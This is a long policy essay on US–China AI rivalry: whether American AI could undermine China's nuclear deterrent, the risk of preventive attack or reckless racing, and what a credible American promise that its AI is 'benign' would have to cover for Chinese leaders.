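# Can the United States show Chinese leaders that its AI development is benign?

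## The rivalry, and why Chinese beliefs about American AI matter

Nearly all the companies at the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) are in the United States and China, and each government treats the other as its main rival in AI. American companies build the strongest systems, and many Americans in government and industry describe the purpose of that work as defensive or humanitarian. Whether that description is true is a separate question from whether Chinese leaders could have good reason to believe it, because a government's honesty does not determine whether it convinces a rival. Here, an AI programme is benign if it poses no significant danger to the other state, whether by design or by accident.

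In the United States, the White House sets export policy and decides whether to use force. Since October 2022, successive administrations have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Pentagon buys AI for military use, and in July 2025 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. These companies, usually called laboratories, build the AI. Several American developers say they are aiming for systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call "powerful AI". (Patell works at GovAI and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or IAPS; both organisations study AI policy.) In China, Xi Jinping and the small group around him at the top of the Communist Party would decide whether to sabotage or attack an American project, advised by the military, the intelligence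 services and state research institutes.

Chinese analysts may not see the sharp line that Americans tend to see between the laboratories and the government. Patell and Guest quote a study of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The study found that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of private American firms as an extension of the state's.

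The size of the American lead in AI depends on how one measures it. American firms have better models and far easier access to advanced chips, but in late 2024 and early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close enough to the frontier to unsettle Washington, despite export controls. The lead that matters for security is the time between one country getting AI that changes the military balance and the other getting it too. That is harder to measure than model quality or chip access, and benchmarks don't show it. A lead of a few months might not matter if armies take years to absorb new technology, but it might matter a great deal if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, because a small lead would then grow.

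### The terms of the argument

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcomes on rivals and keep doing so. A state would have one if it could destroy every enemy missile before launch and prevent anyone from rebuilding.

*Preventive action* is sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as an example. The attacker fears what the rival will be able to do years from now, not an imminent attack.

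In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. If China builds more missile launchers and spreads them out because it fears American sensors, American planners see a bigger Chinese arsenal and respond to that.

*Reassurance* is an attempt to convince a rival that you mean it no harm, as when a government pulls troops back from a border. *Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A remark at a press conference that American AI threatens nobody is cheap talk, because a government that planned to dominate China would say the same thing.

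With these terms, the case for caring about Chinese beliefs has four premises:

1. Powerful AI could give the state that has it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The United States may get it first.
3. Chinese leaders may think that the United States would use it against China.
4. They may then prefer sabotage, attack or a reckless race to waiting.

The argument applies even if Americans mean no harm. Its first premise need not be true either, as long as Chinese leaders believe it or think it likely enough to act on. But the facts limit what a well-informed government will believe, so it makes sense to start with the technical dispute.

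### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

China has nuclear weapons, and a state that can answer any attack with nuclear strikes is very hard to coerce on matters it cares about. To gain a decisive advantage over China, a rival would therefore have to get around its arsenal or neutralize it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of AI-enabled dominance. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) At the lower level, the rival keeps its nuclear deterrent, but the leading state can subdue it by other means, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", AI removes the deterrent. Sensors might reveal submarines underwater, AI might locate every mobile launcher, or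 missile defence might become good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology competition with China, think AI probably won't get anyone to the higher level. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they based their argument on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. To remove that ability, an attacker must destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or intercept the missiles that remain.

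Each route is very hard. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would ruin the plan. China's road-mobile launchers move at night and hide in tunnels and under netting. Missile defences have less than half an hour to track objects moving at some 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit may not destroy them. The attacker also has to do all of this at once, and cannot rehearse it because any realistic test would look like the start of the war.

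Much of what the defender can do in response is crude. Netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks all work without frontier AI, so China could lose the AI race and still keep its deterrent. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic weight and still can't make its government do much that it doesn't want to do.

Patell and Guest are also doubtful. They say a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which depends on a demanding set of technical conditions. They cite work by Mitre and colleagues at RAND, the American policy research institute, in support.

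Rapid AI progress could upset this picture. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that their confidence depends on rivals having time to adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, a window of vulnerability could open before rivals had moved any launchers. Some of the dangerous improvements would also be invisible. China would notice a network of sensors across the Pacific, but it might not notice that American computers had become much better at reading existing satellite images.

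Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case, based on cost, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach so far because the necessary hardware is ruinously expensive, not because physics forbids it. Missile defence is uneconomical if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it becomes economical if automated engineering cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

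Pimpale's own figures give some reason for caution about the factor of ten. He reports that at two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Eliminating both entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the remaining spending, on technicians, materials and components, would also have to shrink by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that much of this remainder is also disguised white-collar labour, and that defence contractors have more waste to cut than commercial firms. He may be right, but this is a forecast about factories and supply chains as much as about AI.

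On balance, the sceptics have the stronger technical argument if AI progress leaves rivals a few years to react. But Chinese planners can't be sure that it will, and even an imperfect disarming strike could frighten them. Winter-Levy describes a long-running split among American nuclear thinkers. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons is pointless if the other 10 percent get through. American government policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that it is worth being able to destroy some of the enemy's weapons. Chinese planners who know this have reason to worry about American AI well before it can find every submarine.

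Such worry changes behaviour on its own. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the less confidence states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to put AI into their nuclear forces in ways that speed up escalation. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more warheads, shorten decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning, long before anyone finishes the satellites and interceptors.

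### Who gets there first, and for what purpose?

In the second premise, Patell and Guest claim only that there is some chance the United States would have powerful AI significantly before others, because it starts with several advantages and a small lead might compound. Critics reply that the lead is less secure than Washington assumes. The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites DeepSeek and the electronics company Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China as signs of how hard it is even to slow Chinese firms, let alone stop them from keeping pace. A lead in models would also take time to become a lead in power, because armed forces have to test new systems, rewrite doctrine and retrain people. Winter-Levy expects that to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, especially where a mistake could start a nuclear war.

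These objections make reassurance easier in some ways and harder in others. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they have less to fear and can wait. They would need confidence in American intentions only while the gap lasted.

The third premise concerns intentions. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the worst case, in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Chinese leaders can find precedents for expecting either trampling or restraint. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its few years of nuclear monopoly after 1945, partly because American leaders did not want to be the aggressor in a new war and thought the public would not tolerate it. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's own nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

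Chinese leaders may not think in these terms at all. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) expects China to follow American AI closely and competently, with help from espionage. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. The Cairo Review judged in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American talk about decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. If that still holds, Chinese fear of trampling may be weak for now, though it could rise quickly as the systems improve.

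Patell and Guest conclude that this doubt leaves room for reassurance. A Chinese government certain of American dominance and hostility would be nearly impossible to reassure. But the real one is probably unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would use it to trample China. All three must be true for China to be trampled. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders give each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. They would then put the danger at 12.5 percent. If American conduct lowered their estimate of the third from 50 to 20 percent, their estimate of the danger would fall to 5 percent.

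Reassurance in this sense only has to lower Chinese leaders' estimate of the threat from American AI enough that waiting looks better to them than acting, even if they still do not trust the United States. How much is enough depends on how bad they think war would be compared with losing their independence, and nobody outside Beijing knows how they weigh the two.

### Would China's leaders attack?

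A state that fears a rival's future strength has a reason to act early. Pimpale notes that sabotage helps the lagging side only before the lead becomes overwhelming, because after that the capable systems already exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes measures that escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Physical attacks on data centres have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. For China the obvious target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American laboratories use. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American firms were close to the goal, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

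Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already shapes the rivalry. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which deters states from trying. They think this arrangement could be stable if governments maintain it carefully, for instance by communicating in advance how they would escalate and by placing data centres far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if laboratories got very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, because missile strikes would then be the only threat left. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.)

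Others think preventive war is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AGI might lead to war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest, surveying the literature, put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of risk estimates. They put *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, an article by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, at the low end.

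Part of this disagreement is about which actions to count. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder are the kind of covert operations that states already carry out against each other without going to war. Someone could think Chinese sabotage of an American training run is quite likely and a Chinese missile strike on Virginia very unlikely. On the narrower question of open war, the low estimate seems better founded, and Winter-Levy gives a good reason for it. Leaders would have to risk a nuclear war, which they can picture clearly, to avoid living in a world where another country had won the AI race. They have much less idea what that world would be like, or whether it would even be so bad.

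Burdette and Demelash's estimate is low, but they also found that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. If the United States is ahead, Chinese leaders have reason to fear both that Americans would use a finished system against them and that Americans would strike Chinese laboratories to stay ahead. An American promise not to use the system against China would not address the fear of a strike, which the analysis rates as the more likely kind of preventive war.

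Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the RAND research on preventive attack in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). His short answer to whether the race makes war more likely was yes, if people believe in powerful AI. He wrote that AI policy people are in a trap, because fully informing leaders about what the technology may do could be what makes them consider an attack. Clumsy reassurance has the same problem, because an American envoy who explains at length that the United States will never use its coming dominance against China also reveals that he expects dominance.

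Much of the analysis written in 2026 focuses less on the exact odds of war than on the beliefs that would raise them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it achieves less. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Patell and Guest suggest, as one option to weigh against others, that the United States show it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They also present a formal model of why this would be hard to show.

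### The cost of a reckless race

Even if the odds of war are very low, Chinese beliefs about American AI would still matter, because a government that fears falling behind can speed up its own AI development, which is easier than attacking. Patell and Guest note in a footnote that the same perception of threat might lead foreign governments to develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace.

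Testing an AI system takes time, as does holding back one that behaves oddly or keeping it out of military networks until engineers understand its failures. Each delay looks more dangerous to a government that believes second place means subjugation. Yet, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every other state as well. American behaviour could therefore help cause a Chinese accident that harms the United States, even if nobody in Beijing decided to harm anyone.

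The same problem is more familiar from nuclear forces. A state worried about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may drive its launchers faster, cut back on radio traffic or give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. These steps make a disarming attack harder but, as Winter-Levy warns, also make an accidental launch more likely.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the choice between racing and slowing down as a game. In the classic prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the AI version, each country races because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. The game changes if both governments come to think that the shared dangers of racing outweigh the benefits of winning. *Equilibrium Strategies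 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misuse and loss of control to a similar model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Reassurance affects the other side of the same calculation by making second place less frightening. It would not remove every reason to hurry, because Chinese firms want customers and the Chinese government wants growth, whatever they think of American intentions. American firms and the US government have the same motives. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. If so, a government has selfish reasons to be careful even without reassurance, but it can act on them more easily when it does not think its survival depends on the next few months.

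## What "benign" would have to mean to Chinese leaders

An American official who tells Chinese leaders that US AI development is benign could mean at least five different things:

1. The systems will not cause accidents that harm China.
2. The United States will not use them to attack China.
3. It will not use them to undermine Communist Party rule.
4. It will not use them to settle the future of Taiwan, or the balance of power in Asia, by coercion.
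5. It will not use them to keep China permanently behind.

Believing one of these claims gives little reason to believe the others. A Chinese leader could be sure that American AI will never get out of control or guide a missile to Shanghai and still expect it to help bring down the Party.

### What an American government could sincerely say

Accidents are the easiest subject, because an AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans too. A government can sincerely say that it wants to prevent accidents, but it can't honestly guarantee that none will happen. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet even make AI systems reliably refuse certain kinds of request. A government can therefore sincerely promise only precautions and early warning. On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined talks with China on testing advanced models before release and keeping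 humans in control, along with a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

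A promise not to attack has to be conditional. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 National Defense Strategy that it did not aim to dominate, strangle or humiliate China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026) that American officials had previously given such reassurances in private, but that recent strategies had not included them. A government could offer these reassurances sincerely and still use AI against Chinese forces once a war had started, and it is hard to imagine a president promising not to.

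The current administration has offered more reassurance about Party rule than one might expect. The Pentagon's strategy rules out any need for regime change and describes a peace that China "can also accept and live under", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) promises good relations without "imposing on them democratic or other social change", as quoted by the Stimson Center. But American policy on this has changed before. According to CSIS, Mike Pompeo, secretary of state at the end of Trump's first term, wanted the United States to induce change in China.

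Taiwan is a harder case. DW reports that the White House strategy makes deterring a conflict over the island a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch". The Pentagon's annual report on China describes the aim as being so strong "that aggression is not even considered", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*. Americans would call this preventing coercion, but if AI helps preserve overmatch, it helps settle the regional balance in America's favour, which Washington openly wants.

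The United States could make a narrower promise, that it will not use AI to push Taiwan towards independence. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that he does not support independence, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But written US policy has become less explicit. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a “near-peer”* observes that Biden's strategy explicitly restated the One China policy and the 2025 strategy does not.

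The assurance Washington comes closest to refusing outright is that it isn't trying to keep China behind. It restricts China's access to advanced chips, and the Commerce Department added new limits on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An official could still sincerely deny wanting China to be poor or wanting the gap to last forever. Intending to lead is different from intending that China never catch up, but chip controls are consistent with both.

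### Regime security and the right to develop

In May 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on what it is trying to protect, *China’s National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press). It covers 20 domains of security, from food to the deep sea to AI, and "political security" comes before the rest. The government calls political security the lifeline of national security and defines its core as the security of state power and the political system, which in China means keeping the Communist Party in power.

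The white paper argues that without political security China would fall into "fragmentation and disarray", and it describes the Party, the people and the country as an inseparable whole. Americans often say that their quarrel is with the Party and that they wish the Chinese people well. In the official Chinese view, drawing that distinction is itself hostile, because it is an attempt to set the people against the Party.

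The same document warns against foreign forces that promote Western ideas of democracy and human rights as "universal values", and against "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those that toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine in the 2000s. Officials have instructions to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. Under a literal reading, any AI system that changes what Chinese people read, or how many of them have jobs, could count as a regime-security problem.

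The right to develop is less familiar to Western readers. In Lima in November 2024, Xi told Joe Biden that China had four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. He added that neither country should deprive the other of that right in order to keep its leading status. This wording comes from the Chinese record, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A Chinese spokesperson traced the list to the two leaders' 2022 meeting in Bali, according to the Macau Post Daily's *Chinese FM spokesperson elaborates on Xi, Biden meeting in Lima*. The Bali meeting took place about a month after Washington's first sweeping restrictions on chip sales.

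Development is a security matter for Beijing as well as an economic one. The white paper lists sustainable economic and social development among China's core interests, alongside sovereignty and territorial integrity. The official English version says stagnation "leads to insecurity", while the Chinese version calls a lack of development the greatest insecurity. The Chinese version also acknowledges that others still control some key technologies, which the English version omits.

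Xi's complaint in Lima was about deprivation, though, and a country can fall behind without being deprived of anything. By his wording, the United States would cross the line by holding China back to stay ahead, but not by doing better research. In practice the United States is doing both, so Chinese leaders can't easily tell how much of the gap comes from each.

Official red lines also deserve some scepticism, since a government loses little by claiming that everything it cares about is vital. Beijing's actions are more informative. American chip controls have been in force for four years, and China has responded mostly with economic measures. When the latest controls appeared, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. But on Taiwan, Beijing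 explicitly keeps the option of using force in its white paper. Chinese leaders may resent being kept behind but not think it worth a war, at least while they expect to catch up.

### Brundage's four conditions

The word "benign" in this debate owes much to Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. Writing before the 2024 American election, Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, defined it as not being a significant danger to third parties. To show this, a company or government that develops or uses AI would have to give outsiders high confidence that it:

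1. will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, enable others to cause one, or have security so lax that thieves could steal its technology and cause one;
2. gives complete and accurate accounts of how it evaluates and reduces risks;
3. gives complete and accurate accounts of how its technology is being used and what uses it restricts;
4. is not currently planning to harm others intentionally, and could not change course without visible signs early enough for others to act.

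Early warning is probably the most valuable of these demands to Beijing, because Washington could change its mind. It is also very hard to provide. An army preparing to invade has to move troops and fuel, but a model used to repair code one day could be used to attack it the next without any visible preparation.

The demands for honesty help China less than they might seem to, because an American government could meet them by truthfully announcing that it uses AI to keep its military edge over China around Taiwan. Brundage also asks militaries to signal benignness only outside deterrence and active conflict. That exception is reasonable, since no army can promise to be harmless to an enemy it is fighting, but it also covers American planning for Taiwan, which is deterrence.

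Good security against theft keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it also has a drawback for Beijing. It shuts out Chinese intelligence, which may be one of Beijing's best ways of finding out what American laboratories are doing.

Brundage leaves economic harm out of his definition. He accepts that a country could see a rival's AI as harmful because it helps the rival outcompete it, but he thinks including this would make the concept too broad to be useful. I think he has a point, because every successful product would otherwise be a threat to somebody. But the exclusion also removes most of what Xi means by the right to develop. A narrower exclusion would leave out losses from ordinary competition but still count deliberate efforts to deny a rival the means to compete. By that standard, US chip controls would not be benign, though US officials would reply that the controls exist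 for security reasons.

The four conditions do not mention regimes. Brundage came closer to Beijing's main concern in a later article with Grace Werner, *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). They recommend reassuring Beijing that the United States does not mean to destabilise its authority. They say that using AI to stir up dissent inside China would make the Party more likely to see American AI as an existential threat.

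### Restraint, a smaller promise

Patell and Guest ask for much less. They use "restraint" to mean not threatening a rival country's survival, even if AI made that easy. Restraint in this sense is compatible with accidents, export controls, espionage and a crushing American victory in a limited war.

It helps that the promise is modest. An American government could sincerely make it without giving up anything it currently says it wants, and it addresses the fear most likely to make a nuclear-armed state gamble on a preventive attack. Patell and Guest consider the obvious objection that Washington should not make concessions to adversaries. They answer that the United States would be acting in its own interest, giving up an option it may never want to use in order to avoid a terrible war.

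Chinese leaders and many Americans would disagree about what has to survive for American AI to count as benign. Suppose American AI helped Chinese citizens overthrow the Party, and China kept its borders under a new government. Many Americans would say that the country had survived, but the Party's leaders would not, because their doctrine closely identifies the Party with the country. An American promise of restraint would therefore have to mention the political system explicitly to be worth much to them.

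Restraint does not cover Taiwan, because China could lose a war over the island and survive. But Beijing treats national unity as a core interest and might fight for it anyway. Restraint could therefore work exactly as intended and still leave the most likely cause of a war between the two countries in place.

### Three hard cases

The table gives a verdict, from Beijing's side, on three systems that most Americans would call benign without hesitation.

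| Meaning of "benign" | A model that cures diseases and widens the American lead | A cyber model built to find flaws for defence | AI that spreads uncensored information in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents | Yes, if nobody can use it to make pathogens | Yes, if it stays within the networks it is testing | Yes |
| No attack on China | Yes, unless the biology feeds into weapons | Only if Americans disclose the flaws they find | Yes |
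| No threat to Party rule | Yes | Yes, unless Americans turn it on China's censorship systems | No |
| No coercion over Taiwan | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| China not kept behind | Only if China can get the tools as well as the drugs | Yes, if the repairs are public | Yes |

The disease model is benign under Brundage's definition if its developer keeps it secure, and it is compatible with restraint. Patell and Guest cite disease eradication as something that could make American AI more attractive to rivals, because they would benefit too. But if Chinese hospitals could buy the drugs while Chinese laboratories couldn't use the model, Chinese patients would live longer while Chinese science fell further behind. That would help one of Beijing's listed core interests, the people's wellbeing, and hurt another, the country's development. Patell and Guest also warn that discoveries made with powerful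 AI could be turned to threatening uses without the AI itself, so a promise about the model would not cover all the discoveries made with it.

Whether Chinese leaders could see the cyber model as benign depends almost entirely on what Americans do with its results. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government repair flaws in open-source code on a large scale, which would help everyone who runs that code, including Chinese companies and ministries. If an intelligence agency kept the same flaws secret, it could use them to break into Chinese networks. Chinese observers could see the published repairs but not how many flaws the agency had held back. Even repairs meant only for defence have a military effect, because in a crisis over Taiwan a United States with well-protected networks would have less to fear from Chinese cyberattacks and could take more risks.

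AI that spreads uncensored information is the clearest case of disagreement about values. A chatbot might, for example, get past China's internet filters and answer questions in Mandarin about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It would hurt nobody physically, and it might help Chinese researchers. It would meet Brundage's conditions if its makers were honest about it and political embarrassment didn't count as harm, but the Party would see it as subversion.

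It may matter who runs the chatbot and why. A company whose product answers history questions truthfully is doing something different from an intelligence service that uses AI to find angry citizens and organise them. Washington could sincerely promise not to use AI to organise Chinese citizens and still refuse to apologise for the company's answers. Beijing would probably still object to both, but it has more to fear from the intelligence service.

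### Does capability threaten whatever the intentions?

All of this may be irrelevant if power is what matters, as many realists would argue. Realists are scholars of international relations who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power. Chinese planners can't know what American leaders intend, and those leaders will be replaced anyway, while the weapons will remain. On this view, a decisive American advantage can't be benign, because the danger is the ability to subjugate China.

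The Pentagon applies a similar standard to China. Its stated goal, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), is to prevent anyone from "being able to dominate us or our allies". This goal concerns what China could do, regardless of its intentions. Chinese leaders could fairly judge American power the same way.

The usual reply is that states judge each other's intentions all the time. Britain and France each have more than 200 nuclear warheads, enough to destroy most large American cities. Washington does not worry about them, but it worries a great deal about North Korea, which has far fewer. Chinese leaders make the same kind of distinction. In 1969, after fighting on the border, they feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Beijing now treats Russia as a partner, even though Russia still has thousands of warheads.

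A realist might answer that the United States can relax about British missiles because it could retaliate, whereas China could not retaliate against a decisive American advantage. Canada is a better test because it could not defeat an American invasion, yet for generations it hardly worried about one. When Trump began talking in late 2024 about making Canada the 51st state, many Canadians became alarmed, although the balance of forces had not changed.

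So intentions matter, even between very unequal states. But none of these cases shows a government winning a suspicious rival's trust through assurances. Washington's confidence in Britain and France rests on decades of alliance, and Beijing's relations with Moscow took many years to mend. Capability also determines how much harm China would suffer if its leaders misjudged Washington's intentions. A Chinese leader might accept a one-in-twenty chance that Washington would use its AI to win a trade dispute, but not the same chance that it would use AI to end Party rule. As American systems become more powerful, the same evidence of good intentions will reassure Beijing less.

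## How Chinese officials and analysts interpret American actions

Chinese leaders have to infer American intentions from what the United States builds, sells, forbids and says. Political scientists have studied for decades how governments make such inferences and how they get them wrong.

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by Robert Jervis, gives the classic account of how a security dilemma can escalate. Each government knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that the other side knows it too. If the other side arms anyway, the government concludes that its rival has hostile plans rather than fears. Jervis called this a spiral, but he didn't think every rivalry was one. Some states are aggressive, and reassuring them can invite an attack. A government has to judge whether its rival is afraid or aggressive from evidence that often fits both.

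Jervis also argued that people see foreign governments as more united and more calculating than they are, so they mistake blunders and quarrels between ministries for part of a plan.

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archival records to compare how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s with how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. Leaders relied on information that was vivid to them, especially their impressions of foreign leaders they had met. Intelligence agencies looked mainly at the rival's military capabilities. If Xi and his intelligence agencies behave similarly, his three meetings with Trump in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, may shape his view of American intentions more than any strategy document does, while the agencies focus on chips and data centres.

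People disagree about what a gesture means even when it requires a sacrifice from the country making it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who had needed reassurance least, and opinion polarised. Standard theory treats the sacrifice as a property of the signal, and so predicts that everyone who sees it should learn roughly the same thing. Suppose one official puts the chance that a rival is hostile at 30 percent and another puts it at 80. After such a gesture, the first might come down to 15 while the second stays at 80, and they would then disagree more than before.

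Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public and found a negativity bias. Participants took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted their conciliatory ones. If Chinese officials share this bias, one new export control could undo the effect of several friendly gestures.

They may not share it to the same degree. The participants in these experiments were ordinary Americans, while Xi's advisers have secret intelligence and far more time to think about the United States. But the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied also had secret intelligence, and they still trusted their own impressions. The experiments support only a reasonable first guess about Beijing.

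### From a board game to American state power

The Chinese military's response to AlphaGo is some of the best evidence of how it interprets American AI. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, seems about as harmless as an AI project can be. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese world champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen the following year, which left Ke "shocked", according to Lawfare.

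Wenquan Xiao analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), the study that Patell and Guest quote. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release produced a significant increase in People's Liberation Army (PLA) publications on military AI, and calls this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. To estimate what the PLA would have published without AlphaGo, Xiao used synthetic control, a method that compares the real case with a weighted mix of cases that the event did not affect. The mix has to track the real case closely before the event, and any gap afterwards is the estimated effect.

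The method can't separate AlphaGo's effect from that of other events that drew attention to AI in the same months, such as the White House's first major report on AI in October 2016. A count of articles also measures interest rather than fear, so Xiao's reading of the texts is important. It confirmed that the officers were drawing conclusions about American power, even though DeepMind was a British company working on a board game.

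Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, offers an explanation for this kind of inference. Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and rivals become more afraid when they can't tell which use a state intends. Kot argues that how hard this is to tell depends on the country as well as the technology. It is harder when private firms are subordinate to the state, because the state can order them to help the military, and when civilian and military industry are closely integrated, because civilian advances will then be used in weapons.

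Kot wrote about how Americans see China, but the same tests apply to how China sees the United States. American companies are more independent of their government than Chinese ones, and they can sue it or refuse its contracts. The United States looks less reassuring on integration, because the Pentagon buys AI from the same laboratories that sell chatbots to the public. PLA researchers exaggerated when they treated DeepMind as an arm of American power in 2016, but the same claim about today's leading laboratories would be less of an exaggeration. Kot cautions that the thesis rests on a single case and that the contrast between a free American market and Chinese state capitalism can be overstated.

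### What Chinese experts tell Americans

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese expert opinion comes from people who take part in unofficial talks with Americans. Since 2019, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays in English.

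None of these writers claims that the United States intends to use AI to destroy China. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, complains that American policy has shifted from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that talk of winning the AI race now dominates. She wants Washington to stop treating China only as a rival, and worries more about misunderstanding than about an American plan against China.

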